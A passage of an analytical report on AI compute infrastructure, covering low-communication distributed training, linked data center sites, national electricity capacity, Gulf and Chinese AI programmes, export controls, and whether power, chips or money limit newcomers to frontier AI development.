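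Google's newest version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site fails, the others carry on. A site could therefore also shut down for a few hours when the grid is short of power, without stopping the whole run.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with conventional training. The table shows the paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight groups of chips. The bandwidth figures come from a company post, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

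| Measure | Conventional | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on text tests | 70.1 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image tests | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Share of computing time doing useful work, with frequent simulated failures | 58% | 88% |
| Bandwidth needed across eight data centers (simulated) | 198 gigabits a second | 0.84 gigabits a second |

Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. According to Douillard, this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training would have been over the same links.

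### What low-communication training loses

When sites train copies of a model separately, the copies diverge, and the loss in quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computing. To compensate, a developer would need 1.5 times as many operations, which would raise the power for a 10²⁶-operation run on H100s from 45 MW to about 68 MW. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need six times as many operations.

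Google's newer results suggest a smaller loss. In its conventional runs, increasing computing about 20-fold raised the average text score by 10 points. At that rate, losing a third of the computing should lower the score by a little over 1 point, but Decoupled DiLoCo lowered it by only 0.3. Random variation between runs could explain part of the difference.

Nobody has published a test of these methods on a model near frontier scale. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/3,000 of 10²⁶. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found in small runs that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow, which is encouraging for larger runs.

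### A 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites

Companies with their own fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan to spread a 10 GW training run over the eastern United States using ordinary data parallelism. The plan would put data centers next to 23 existing gas plants that rarely run at full output, in an area from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia.

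| Part of the design | Value |
|---|---|
| Spare power at each site | 300–800 MW |
| Fibre ring | 4,800 km, carrying 6,000 terabits a second |
| Model | 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion in use at a time |
| Training data | 2,000 trillion tokens |
| Total operations | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Training steps | 1.8 million, just under 5 seconds each |
| Time for one exchange | About 0.22 seconds |
| Extra training time | At most 5 days on a 100-day run |
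| Cost of the network | $410 million |

Sending the data takes up most of the 0.22 seconds, and the signal's trip along the fibre takes only 24 milliseconds. Laying the cable costs about $290 million, and the switches cost another $120 million. The total is less than 1 percent of the $90 billion that Epoch AI budgets for building the data centers, excluding chips.

The time penalty depends heavily on the batch size, the amount of data the sites process between exchanges. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, extrapolating from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million tokens. At that size, the run would need about 32 million exchanges, which would add about 80 days if training paused during each one. More fibre could reduce this to about nine days, the total time the signals spend travelling.

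Large batches may be necessary even at a single site. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concludes that moving data between chips will limit training beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ operations unless batches become much larger.

The power supply is less certain than the network. Epoch AI uses the idle gas plants as a rough guide to where electricity might be available, but says they probably could not provide that much capacity. A developer would also have to negotiate with many utilities and local governments, and get permits for cables across several states.

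### When is one site no longer enough?

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites as long as they can find the power, because one site is simpler to run and can support any training method. It expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and a preference for linked sites once companies need more than 10 GW. Between those sizes, the choice depends on what utilities will offer. Connection requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

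Companies have since planned larger single sites and linked smaller ones. Epoch AI knew of no planned data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation, but the one at Shackelford will have more than 2 GW. OpenAI's Ohio lease is for 10 GW at one site. Microsoft began linking sites when each was still well below a gigawatt.

### Linked sites in use

Microsoft opened its Fairwater site in Atlanta in October 2025 and connected it to the one it was building in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work across several places. The company laid some of the fibre for the network and reused cables it had bought years earlier. It added 120,000 miles of fibre in one year, increasing its total by more than 25 percent.

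Linking its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites gives Microsoft a much larger machine than either site alone. Epoch AI put Wisconsin at about 450,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026 and expected Atlanta to reach 740,000 in June. Together they would have about 1.19 million, compared with 760,000 at the largest single site in late May. Microsoft designed the network to train one model across states, but it did not name a model trained that way in its announcements.

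Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5, a leading model, among several buildings using data parallelism. Epoch AI guesses that there were two to four buildings close together, drawing about 40 MW in total, though the total could be from 20 to 200 MW. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart.

Google probably has the most to gain from better ways of linking sites. By the end of May 2026, Epoch AI had found 13 Google sites in operation, with about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in total and no more than 310,000 at any one site. If Google could use them all for one training run, it would have more than twice the computing capacity of the largest single site without applying for another grid connection.

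Smaller companies can link sites too. WhiteFiber, a small AI cloud provider, connects two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of dark fibre, cable already in the ground that customers light with their own equipment. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the service went on sale in October. WEKA, which supplies the storage, says in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) that the link carries 136 terabits a second. At that rate, exchanging gradients for a trillion-parameter model would take about 0.12 seconds.

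### Models trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers that link their own clusters from communities that train models over the internet. The internet projects use far less computing power. The table shows the size of the three largest internet projects with available figures, calculating operations as six per parameter per token. It includes Llama 2, which Meta trained in its own data centers and released in 2023, for comparison. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25 percent.

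| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues released in March 2026, is the best evidence that training over the internet can produce a decent model. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the run. Because the organisers did not know the participants, software checked whether each update improved the model, and the project paid contributors. The model was about as good as Llama 2, which is almost three years older.

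Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI had estimated that frontier models took about 1,000 times as much computation as models trained over the internet, using xAI's Grok 4 for comparison, which it thinks took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's disclosure about its training runs suggests that the gap to some leading models is smaller.

It is still very large. So far, internet training has handled only runs that a modest number of rented chips could also do. At the rates used earlier for H100s, about 150 chips, drawing around 0.2 MW, could have trained Covenant-72B in 90 days. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would have cost about $660,000.

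Donated computing can support a larger training run than pooled computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open research project that is training a much larger model on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. The model uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens, which requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is five times as many as Covenant-72B required, but a fortieth of 10²⁶.

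Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, and doubted that this would happen this decade. Covenant-72B gives little reason to expect it sooner, because the model falls within the range of sizes Epoch AI had already reported, and its organisers had to extend the training schedule since too few participants joined.

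Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, shows how much computing more participants might provide. At its peak, the project, which simulates proteins, had enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. But its volunteers donated their home computers' spare time to medical research. AI training needs expensive chips, which their owners can usually rent out instead of donating.

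### What linked sites change for a newcomer

For a first model, a newcomer could divide roughly 60 MW of facility power among three 20 MW sites, each below the 25 MW threshold for AEP Ohio's data center tariff. Laying 83 km of new cable would cost about $4.4 million at Epoch AI's rate, a tiny fraction of the data centers' $1.7 billion cost. However, splitting a project within a congested region may not shorten the wait for power, because all the sites in AEP Ohio's study needed the same regional upgrade.

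Using several small sites to reach a gigawatt helps a newcomer less than it helps a hyperscaler. Under AEP Ohio's terms, seventeen 60 MW sites would need about as much collateral as one gigawatt site. The newcomer would also have to find land, equipment and a willing local government 17 times. A hyperscaler has already done this at many of its sites, and may own the fibre between them.

Much of a frontier developer's computing does not need fast links between sites. Separate experiments can run in separate places, and so can copies of a finished model that serve customers. Reinforcement learning is also easy to split across sites, because a site can generate attempts with a slightly outdated version of the model and send back only the results. The INTELLECT-2 project did this over the internet with more than 800 machines, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing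 as those updating the model. A newcomer could therefore train at one 45 MW site and do most of its other work on whatever capacity it could find elsewhere, but it would still need about as much power in total as its competitors.

Low-communication training could be more useful to a coalition whose members already have some electricity. Eight universities or companies with 8.5 MW of H100s each would have 68 MW together, enough for the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation run even with the 1.5-fold loss that Epoch AI estimated. They could use ordinary business internet connections and, if Google's results hold at this scale, different generations of chips. But the run would be more than 200 times as large as Covenant-72B's, and the members would have to commit their chips to it for three months and agree on who controls the model.

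## Which states can supply gigawatt sites, and what do sovereign funds add?

Roughly twenty countries generate enough electricity to run a gigawatt AI site, but the United States and China account for nearly all frontier training. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a much smaller grid but can buy American chips, and its state funds invest heavily in American developers and data centers.

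### What a programme would take from national grids

Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. It estimates that 30 GW would be about 5 percent of the US electricity supply, 2.5 percent of China's, 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

Epoch AI uses the phrase "power generation capacity", but it calculated the shares from the electricity each country generated in 2024. The percentages therefore compare a constant draw of 30 GW with each country's average output that year. They do not measure how much a country's power plants could produce if they all ran at once, or how much of their output is spare.

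To test whether a country outside the United States and China could host a frontier developer, 5 GW is a more realistic threshold than 30 GW. Anthropic was heading for about 5 GW across all its sites by the end of 2026. The table scales Epoch AI's percentages to smaller programmes.

| Country | Average output implied | 1 GW | 5 GW | 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,200 GW | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
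| United States | 600 GW | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Japan | 120 GW | 0.8% | 4% | 25% |
| France | 60 GW | 1.7% | 8% | 50% |
| Britain | 33 GW | 3% | 15% | 90% |

A small grid does not rule a country out. The UAE is one of the most attractive places to build, even though 5 GW would be a larger share of demand there than in Britain. Its planned 5 GW campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

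Speed is the main reason some countries are better places to build data centers than others. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the returns on a data center in different countries. A one-year delay would cost a 100 MW site in the United States more than $500 million over its life, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. The UAE ranks first and the United States second, followed by Finland, Canada and India. Germany, where projects take longest, ranks last.

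The order could change quickly. India would rise to second place if it built a year faster, and the UAE would fall to fourth if war delayed its projects by a year and a half. A country can also rank high and still have too little electricity to spare for a very large campus. Finland generates about 9 GW on average, so a 5 GW campus would use more than half of its output.

### Plans in the Gulf

The table separates what each programme can run now from what its backers plan. The figures for Stargate UAE and Horinger are IT power, and the gigafactory figure is converted from a planned number of chips.

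| Programme | Operating in late 2026 | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | None by mid-November; 200 MW expected in December | 1 GW by January 2028, within a 5 GW campus |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | – | Over 6 GW |
| Campus near Paris | None | 1.4 GW |
| EU AI gigafactories | None | Up to five, of about 0.2 GW each |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 351 MW by early 2028 |

The American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the consortium building it with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI.

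The opening dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* are uncertain. Its latest detailed satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. Epoch AI based the December opening date partly on progress at a similar data center in Ajman, which is more than a year late.

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reported that the first gigawatt will probably be built on the original site and the rest spread across the country. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Connecting the sites with fibre would cost little in such a small country, but air defences and blast-resistant buildings are expenses a developer in Texas does not have.

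Saudi Arabia's plans are larger and less certain. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi business newspaper, reported in September that Humain plans more than 6 GW and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion for data centers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, the Public Investment Fund, backs Humain. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, including chips, 6 GW would cost about $230 billion, and the initial $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW.

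### Europe's campuses and gigafactories

In June 2026, Europe's major known AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what industry leaders built years earlier.

One of these projects is a 1.4 GW campus near Paris. Its partners, which include Mistral, Nvidia, the French state bank Bpifrance and the Emirati investment firm MGX, announced it in May 2025 and aimed to open the first part in 2028. The campus would use a little over 2 percent of France's average electricity output, so the country generates enough power for it, but long queues for grid connections make it harder to deliver that much to one site.

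In 2025 the European Commission planned up to five publicly supported AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, for European companies and researchers to use. If the chips were Nvidia GB200s, each site would need about 210 MW of IT power, enough for seven simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A European newcomer could train a first model at one of them. But all five sites together would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than SpaceX's Colossus 2 site had by late 2026.

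### China has the electricity but not the chips

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, according to Epoch AI's comparison, but electricity alone has not put it ahead in AI. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's continuing construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap.

China has also built many data centers. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 GW there, compared with 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026. Both totals cover data centers of every kind.

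China has much less AI computing than the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Yam News (2026), reporting on the same research, put China's share of the number of chips higher, at about 18 percent, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI sites at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity in three steps:

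1. On satellite images, they found four finished buildings with enough cooling for AI chips.
2. They looked for signs of use, such as vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" that indicate moving fans. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
3. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, assuming four months between sale and use.

The estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was about 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

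Epoch AI's list of sites now gives higher figures for Colossus 2. These figures make it the largest site by power as well as computing, and reduce Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. The table combines them with the power estimate in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Measure | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 ÷ Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW | 7.3 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5 |
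| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 18 |

Colossus 2 therefore has 7.3 times as much power and does 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt, which together give the 18-fold gap. The difference in efficiency comes mainly from the chips. A 910C does about 76 percent as much computing as an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each do about 2.5 times as much as an H100.

Huawei would struggle to fill a much larger site with chips, so the difference in power does not show that it is short of electricity. It had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together, they would provide as much computing power as about 690,000 H100s, less than half that of Colossus 2. At Horinger's efficiency, they would need about 1.4 GW of IT power, or 0.12 percent of China's average electricity output.

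Inefficient chips are a smaller problem where electricity is plentiful. Electricity is only about 7 percent of a site's yearly cost, so using 2.5 times as much would add about 10 percent, plus the cost of more buildings and cooling.

Making more chips is much harder. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, because export controls restrict its purchases abroad. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Huawei to have about one-eleventh as much usable memory as Nvidia and to get one-ninth as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, its output would rise only to about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

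Chinese developers also use smuggled American chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, though the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, not much more than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

Access to American chips greatly increases the computing capacity a site can get from its power. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to have 2.8 times as much power as Horinger by early 2028, but 14 times as much computing capacity.

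### Do export licences give the United States a veto?

The Gulf states need American permission to buy that many chips. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers in return for access to the chips. Under the reported agreements, G42, Oracle or the two together could buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about enough for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. Filling a gigawatt with GB200 chips at that pace would take almost five years.

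The United States then loosened its rules in July 2026, letting the UAE government and approved companies buy AI chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42 and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI.

For these companies, the United States has given up its veto over individual shipments. It can still change the rule, and the UAE could not buy as many chips elsewhere, because Huawei makes too few even for China. Chips already in the country would keep working, but they would fall behind newer ones within a few years. The rules also change often, so a company planning a Gulf site for 2030 cannot count on today's terms. The Commerce Department finalised an AI export rule in November 2026, only four months after the one for the UAE (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's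 resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

The veto is stronger against newcomers. An Emirati start-up without approval still needs a licence, while G42 does not, which is a barrier to entry by Stigler's definition. The July rule covers only the UAE, so it does not help Humain.

### What sovereign funds buy

MGX, a fund backed by the UAE government, has bought into several stages of the AI supply chain. It has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it was one of Stargate's four initial investors in January 2025. In October 2025, it joined a group including BlackRock, Nvidia and Microsoft that agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which had more than 5 GW of operating and planned capacity. Another Abu Dhabi fund, ADQ, is partnering with Energy Capital Partners to build power plants for data centers, mainly in the United States.

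A sovereign fund with a minority stake in an AI developer is entitled to a share of the profits, but usually has no right to direct training or copy the model. Owning data centers or power plants gives the fund more influence over which new companies can enter the field.

Sovereign funds could help companies enter frontier AI when banks would refuse to lend to them. These funds can wait many years for a return, and a state that wants its own AI industry may accept a loss. A fund could build a site for a start-up without asking Google or Broadcom to guarantee the rent.

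So far, MGX has made most of its known AI investments in companies that were already leading, and the UAE's agreement with Washington directs more money to American sites. Gulf money has therefore probably done more to help established developers grow than to create new ones. The campus near Paris is a partial exception, because Mistral is a partner in it.

Political connections may also affect who gets chips. The Commerce Department has promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). MGX had earlier paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company tied to President Trump's family. This does not prove that the payment influenced the export rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about the decision.

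### Hosting, owning and controlling

The country that hosts a site, the company that owns the chips and the party that controls the model trained on them can all be different. Four parties, for example, have different powers over Stargate UAE.

| Party | Role | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government | Host | Cut off the power, change the law or seize the site |
| G42 | Probable owner of the chips | Decide who uses them when OpenAI's contract ends |
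| OpenAI | Developer | Train the model and decide who may use it |
| US government | Regulator of chip exports | Restrict further deliveries |

Seizing the site would hurt OpenAI without making the UAE a frontier developer. The UAE would get the buildings and chips but not OpenAI's staff or the rest of its computing capacity. OpenAI could try to delete its models from the machines first, and the United States would probably stop sending chips.

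The location of a company's headquarters can be just as misleading. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and compares where companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies appear in nine positions, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies account for one. Hosting either the headquarters or the work is not enough to give a government control. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company.

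### How many states could host or develop a frontier model?

A site with 1 GW of IT power needs at least 1.2 GW from the grid. A country that will give one site up to 5 percent of its output needs an average output of about 25 GW to supply it. Roughly twenty countries generate that much, including Brazil, Turkey and Vietnam. The threshold is only a rough guide, since the UAE is an exception with a lower output.

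Far fewer countries will have such a site soon. Epoch AI lists only two sites above a gigawatt of IT power, both in the United States. The UAE could be next, in early 2028, if the war does not delay it. Canada and India could plausibly follow, as could France and Saudi Arabia if their projects go ahead. China could easily power a gigawatt site, but filling it at Horinger's efficiency would take more than two-thirds of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

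Only the United States and China have developers that train at or near the frontier today. The two states account for nearly all the training computation in Epoch AI's database of notable models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

More states could produce one strong model. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 27 to 45 MW, which all of the roughly twenty countries could supply. They would also need chips, several hundred million dollars for the run and the research behind it, and people who know how to train such a model. France has Mistral, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia have well-funded, state-backed AI companies. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea could probably gather a team as well, so a reasonable guess is that five to ten states besides the United States and China could train one.

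To stay at the frontier, a developer needs gigawatts of up-to-date chips, and only American companies now have them. Chinese developers have kept their open-weight models fairly close to the leaders with far less computing power.

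## Is power, rather than chips, money or skill, what keeps newcomers out?

Power limits how fast the AI industry can grow, but it probably hasn't been the main barrier to newcomers at the frontier so far. OpenAI's power capacity grew almost tenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the number of developers close behind the leaders has risen since 2023. Scarce power hurts newcomers mostly by raising the price of computing, which companies with large revenues can pay more easily.

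### How many developers are near the frontier?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of AI models into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. When the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

The table shows the number of developers whose best model was within a given distance of the top score. The scores and release dates are from Epoch AI's data as of September 1, 2026.

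| Distance from the top score | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5.5 points | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 points | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 points | 6 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Small changes can alter the five-point count. In August 2026, Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, missed the cutoff by 0.15 points and Google missed it by 0.36, so loosening it by half a point would double the count. Gaps that small mean very little, because Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the top model, Claude Fable 5, is more than six points wide. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds new test results.

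The counts also depend on release dates. They are low at the end of 2024 because OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, that December. A month later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, which scored within three points of o1.

In late October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 169 and Google scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Anthropic's new model scored 174, eight points above Google's October model.

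Progress has also sped up, so the same gap in points now represents less time. The top score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and by 14 a year after them. At those rates, a five-point gap in 2023 equaled ten months of progress, while a ten-point gap now equals less than nine months. Only one developer was within about ten months of the best model at the end of 2023, compared with eight within nine months in August 2026.

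The ten-point group's membership has also changed. Mistral, 01.AI and Stability AI belonged to it in 2023 but not in August 2026, when Mistral's best model was 20 points behind. By then, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot and xAI had joined.

The group grew as the leaders' sites got bigger. If power were the main barrier, the group should have shrunk, so its growth is evidence that power is not the main barrier. The evidence is not strong, because some of the 2026 models used capacity that developers had secured before the queues became so long, and more companies might have entered if power had been plentiful.

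### SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic

xAI got Colossus 1 running quickly in 2024 with rented gas turbines, but in 2026 its new owner, SpaceX, rented the whole site to a rival. The companies announced the deal on May 6, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). It gave Anthropic more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month, while xAI continued to use Colossus 2 (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

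Anthropic needed the capacity urgently. In late March, some of its heaviest users were reaching five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. The company had planned for growth of ten times a year, but Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter.

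SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the filing for its share offering. Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, for a total of nearly $45 billion. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

The price also covers part of Colossus 2. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add capacity there throughout June, Techopedia reported, but it is unclear how much. If the $15 billion a year bought only Colossus 1's 300 MW, Anthropic would be paying about $50 million per megawatt a year, twice the price in Nebius's newest contracts. At Nebius's price, the same money would rent 600 MW, about half of which would have to come from Colossus 2. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

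Either way, SpaceX earns a lot from having built early. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 600 MW data center with its chips would cost about $23 billion. The rent would cover that in around 18 months, not counting running costs.

But early access to power did not give xAI the best model. When the companies announced the lease, xAI's best model was almost ten points behind OpenAI's. By mid-August, after giving up Colossus 1, xAI was about six points behind the leader. Colossus 2 was growing during those months, so xAI's total power had not fallen. Still, a shortage of 300 MW clearly had not been holding it back.

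The lease suggests that a lead in power keeps earning a company money but does not by itself produce a lead in AI. The company can rent its power to whoever has the most use for it. In this case that was Anthropic, which already had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and could afford $1.25 billion a month. A newcomer that could not pay as much would have lost the site to Anthropic.

SpaceX also keeps some control over Anthropic, its tenant. If SpaceX needs the site for its own models, it can take back capacity equal to at least a fifth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, giving only enough notice for one 90-day training run. Anthropic can leave on the same terms, for example if its own sites open early.

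### Is power the tightest limit?

Developers wait six years or more for power in central Ohio, and such waits are the best evidence that power holds them back. Anthropic told investors that access to power limits data center expansion in the United States and elsewhere. In a statement on electricity prices, it wrote that training a single frontier model will soon require gigawatts and that the US AI industry will need at least 50 GW over the next several years.

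The prediction about training is far from what Anthropic has disclosed about its recent models, most of which took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A gigawatt of GB200 chips could do 37 times that many in 90 days. Anthropic also wants the government to help get data centers built quickly, which gives it a reason to stress the need for power. The 50 GW figure is more plausible because it includes research and serving customers.

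Local opposition could make power harder to get. In November 2026, US voters passed about 38 of 44 proposed limits on data centers, according to unofficial results reported in *AI data center limits pass as voters reshape the buildout* (Linford, 2026). Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect 45 percent of planned US capacity. Such bans would favour companies that already own sites by making those sites more valuable.

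Other analysts think US supply can grow fast enough. Fifty gigawatts is less than the 76 GW that Ostrovsky estimated the grid could free up if data centers partly shut down at peak times. SemiAnalysis found that developers had overcome the turbine shortage more easily than many had feared. If these analysts are right, most companies will be able to get power by building their own plants, which would add about 13 percent to the cost of the rest of the site.

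There is also little sign of chips piling up for lack of electricity. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave took about three months to install chips and start earning money from them in May 2025, but only weeks by late 2025. If power were the tightest limit, that delay should have grown. This test is imperfect, because a careful company orders chips only when it expects to have a building ready for them.

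### Chips and memory

China offers the clearest comparison between power and chips because it has plenty of electricity but too few chips. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, and abundant electricity has not closed the gap. But China's chip shortage is partly due to export controls, which don't apply to a newcomer in Texas or Paris.

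Outside China, chips are scarce because manufacturers are wary of building too many factories. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the AI supply chain, told Scientific American that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, cannot afford to run a new factory much below 80 percent of capacity. TSMC therefore wants firm orders before it expands. It planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026. Heim said memory makers were also short of clean rooms, the dust-free spaces where they make chips.

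This favours customers that can commit to large orders years in advance. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned that even Anthropic might have to accept lower-quality computing because OpenAI was locking up the best supply, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

A newcomer that wants to train only one model needs far fewer chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.16 percent of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. Chips, like power, are a much bigger problem for a company trying to stay at the frontier than for one training its first model.

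### Money

Developers have to order computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against ordering too much. Unlike a company with several products, a start-up with one model has no other use for spare capacity.

The sums are also far more than most investors could provide. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic has raised $141 billion since it was founded and still had $131 billion of that in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

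That much unspent cash also suggests that money does not limit Anthropic. At $38 billion per gigawatt, $131 billion would buy about 3.4 GW, more than twice what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, but the sites would take years to build. Epoch AI likewise concluded from Anthropic's borrowing that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier developers. Matt Jacobson, whose firm has invested in Anthropic several times, told Semafor that he had wondered how the company would find enough computing capacity to meet demand. The deal with SpaceX solved that problem, at least for a while.

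A lack of money probably separates newcomers from established developers more than a lack of power, chips or skill does. Established developers are short of other things, but they can often spend money to get around those shortages. Anthropic, for example, rented a rival's data center and reportedly bought another company's place in the queue for generators. A newcomer without that kind of money has to wait.

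### Skill and algorithms

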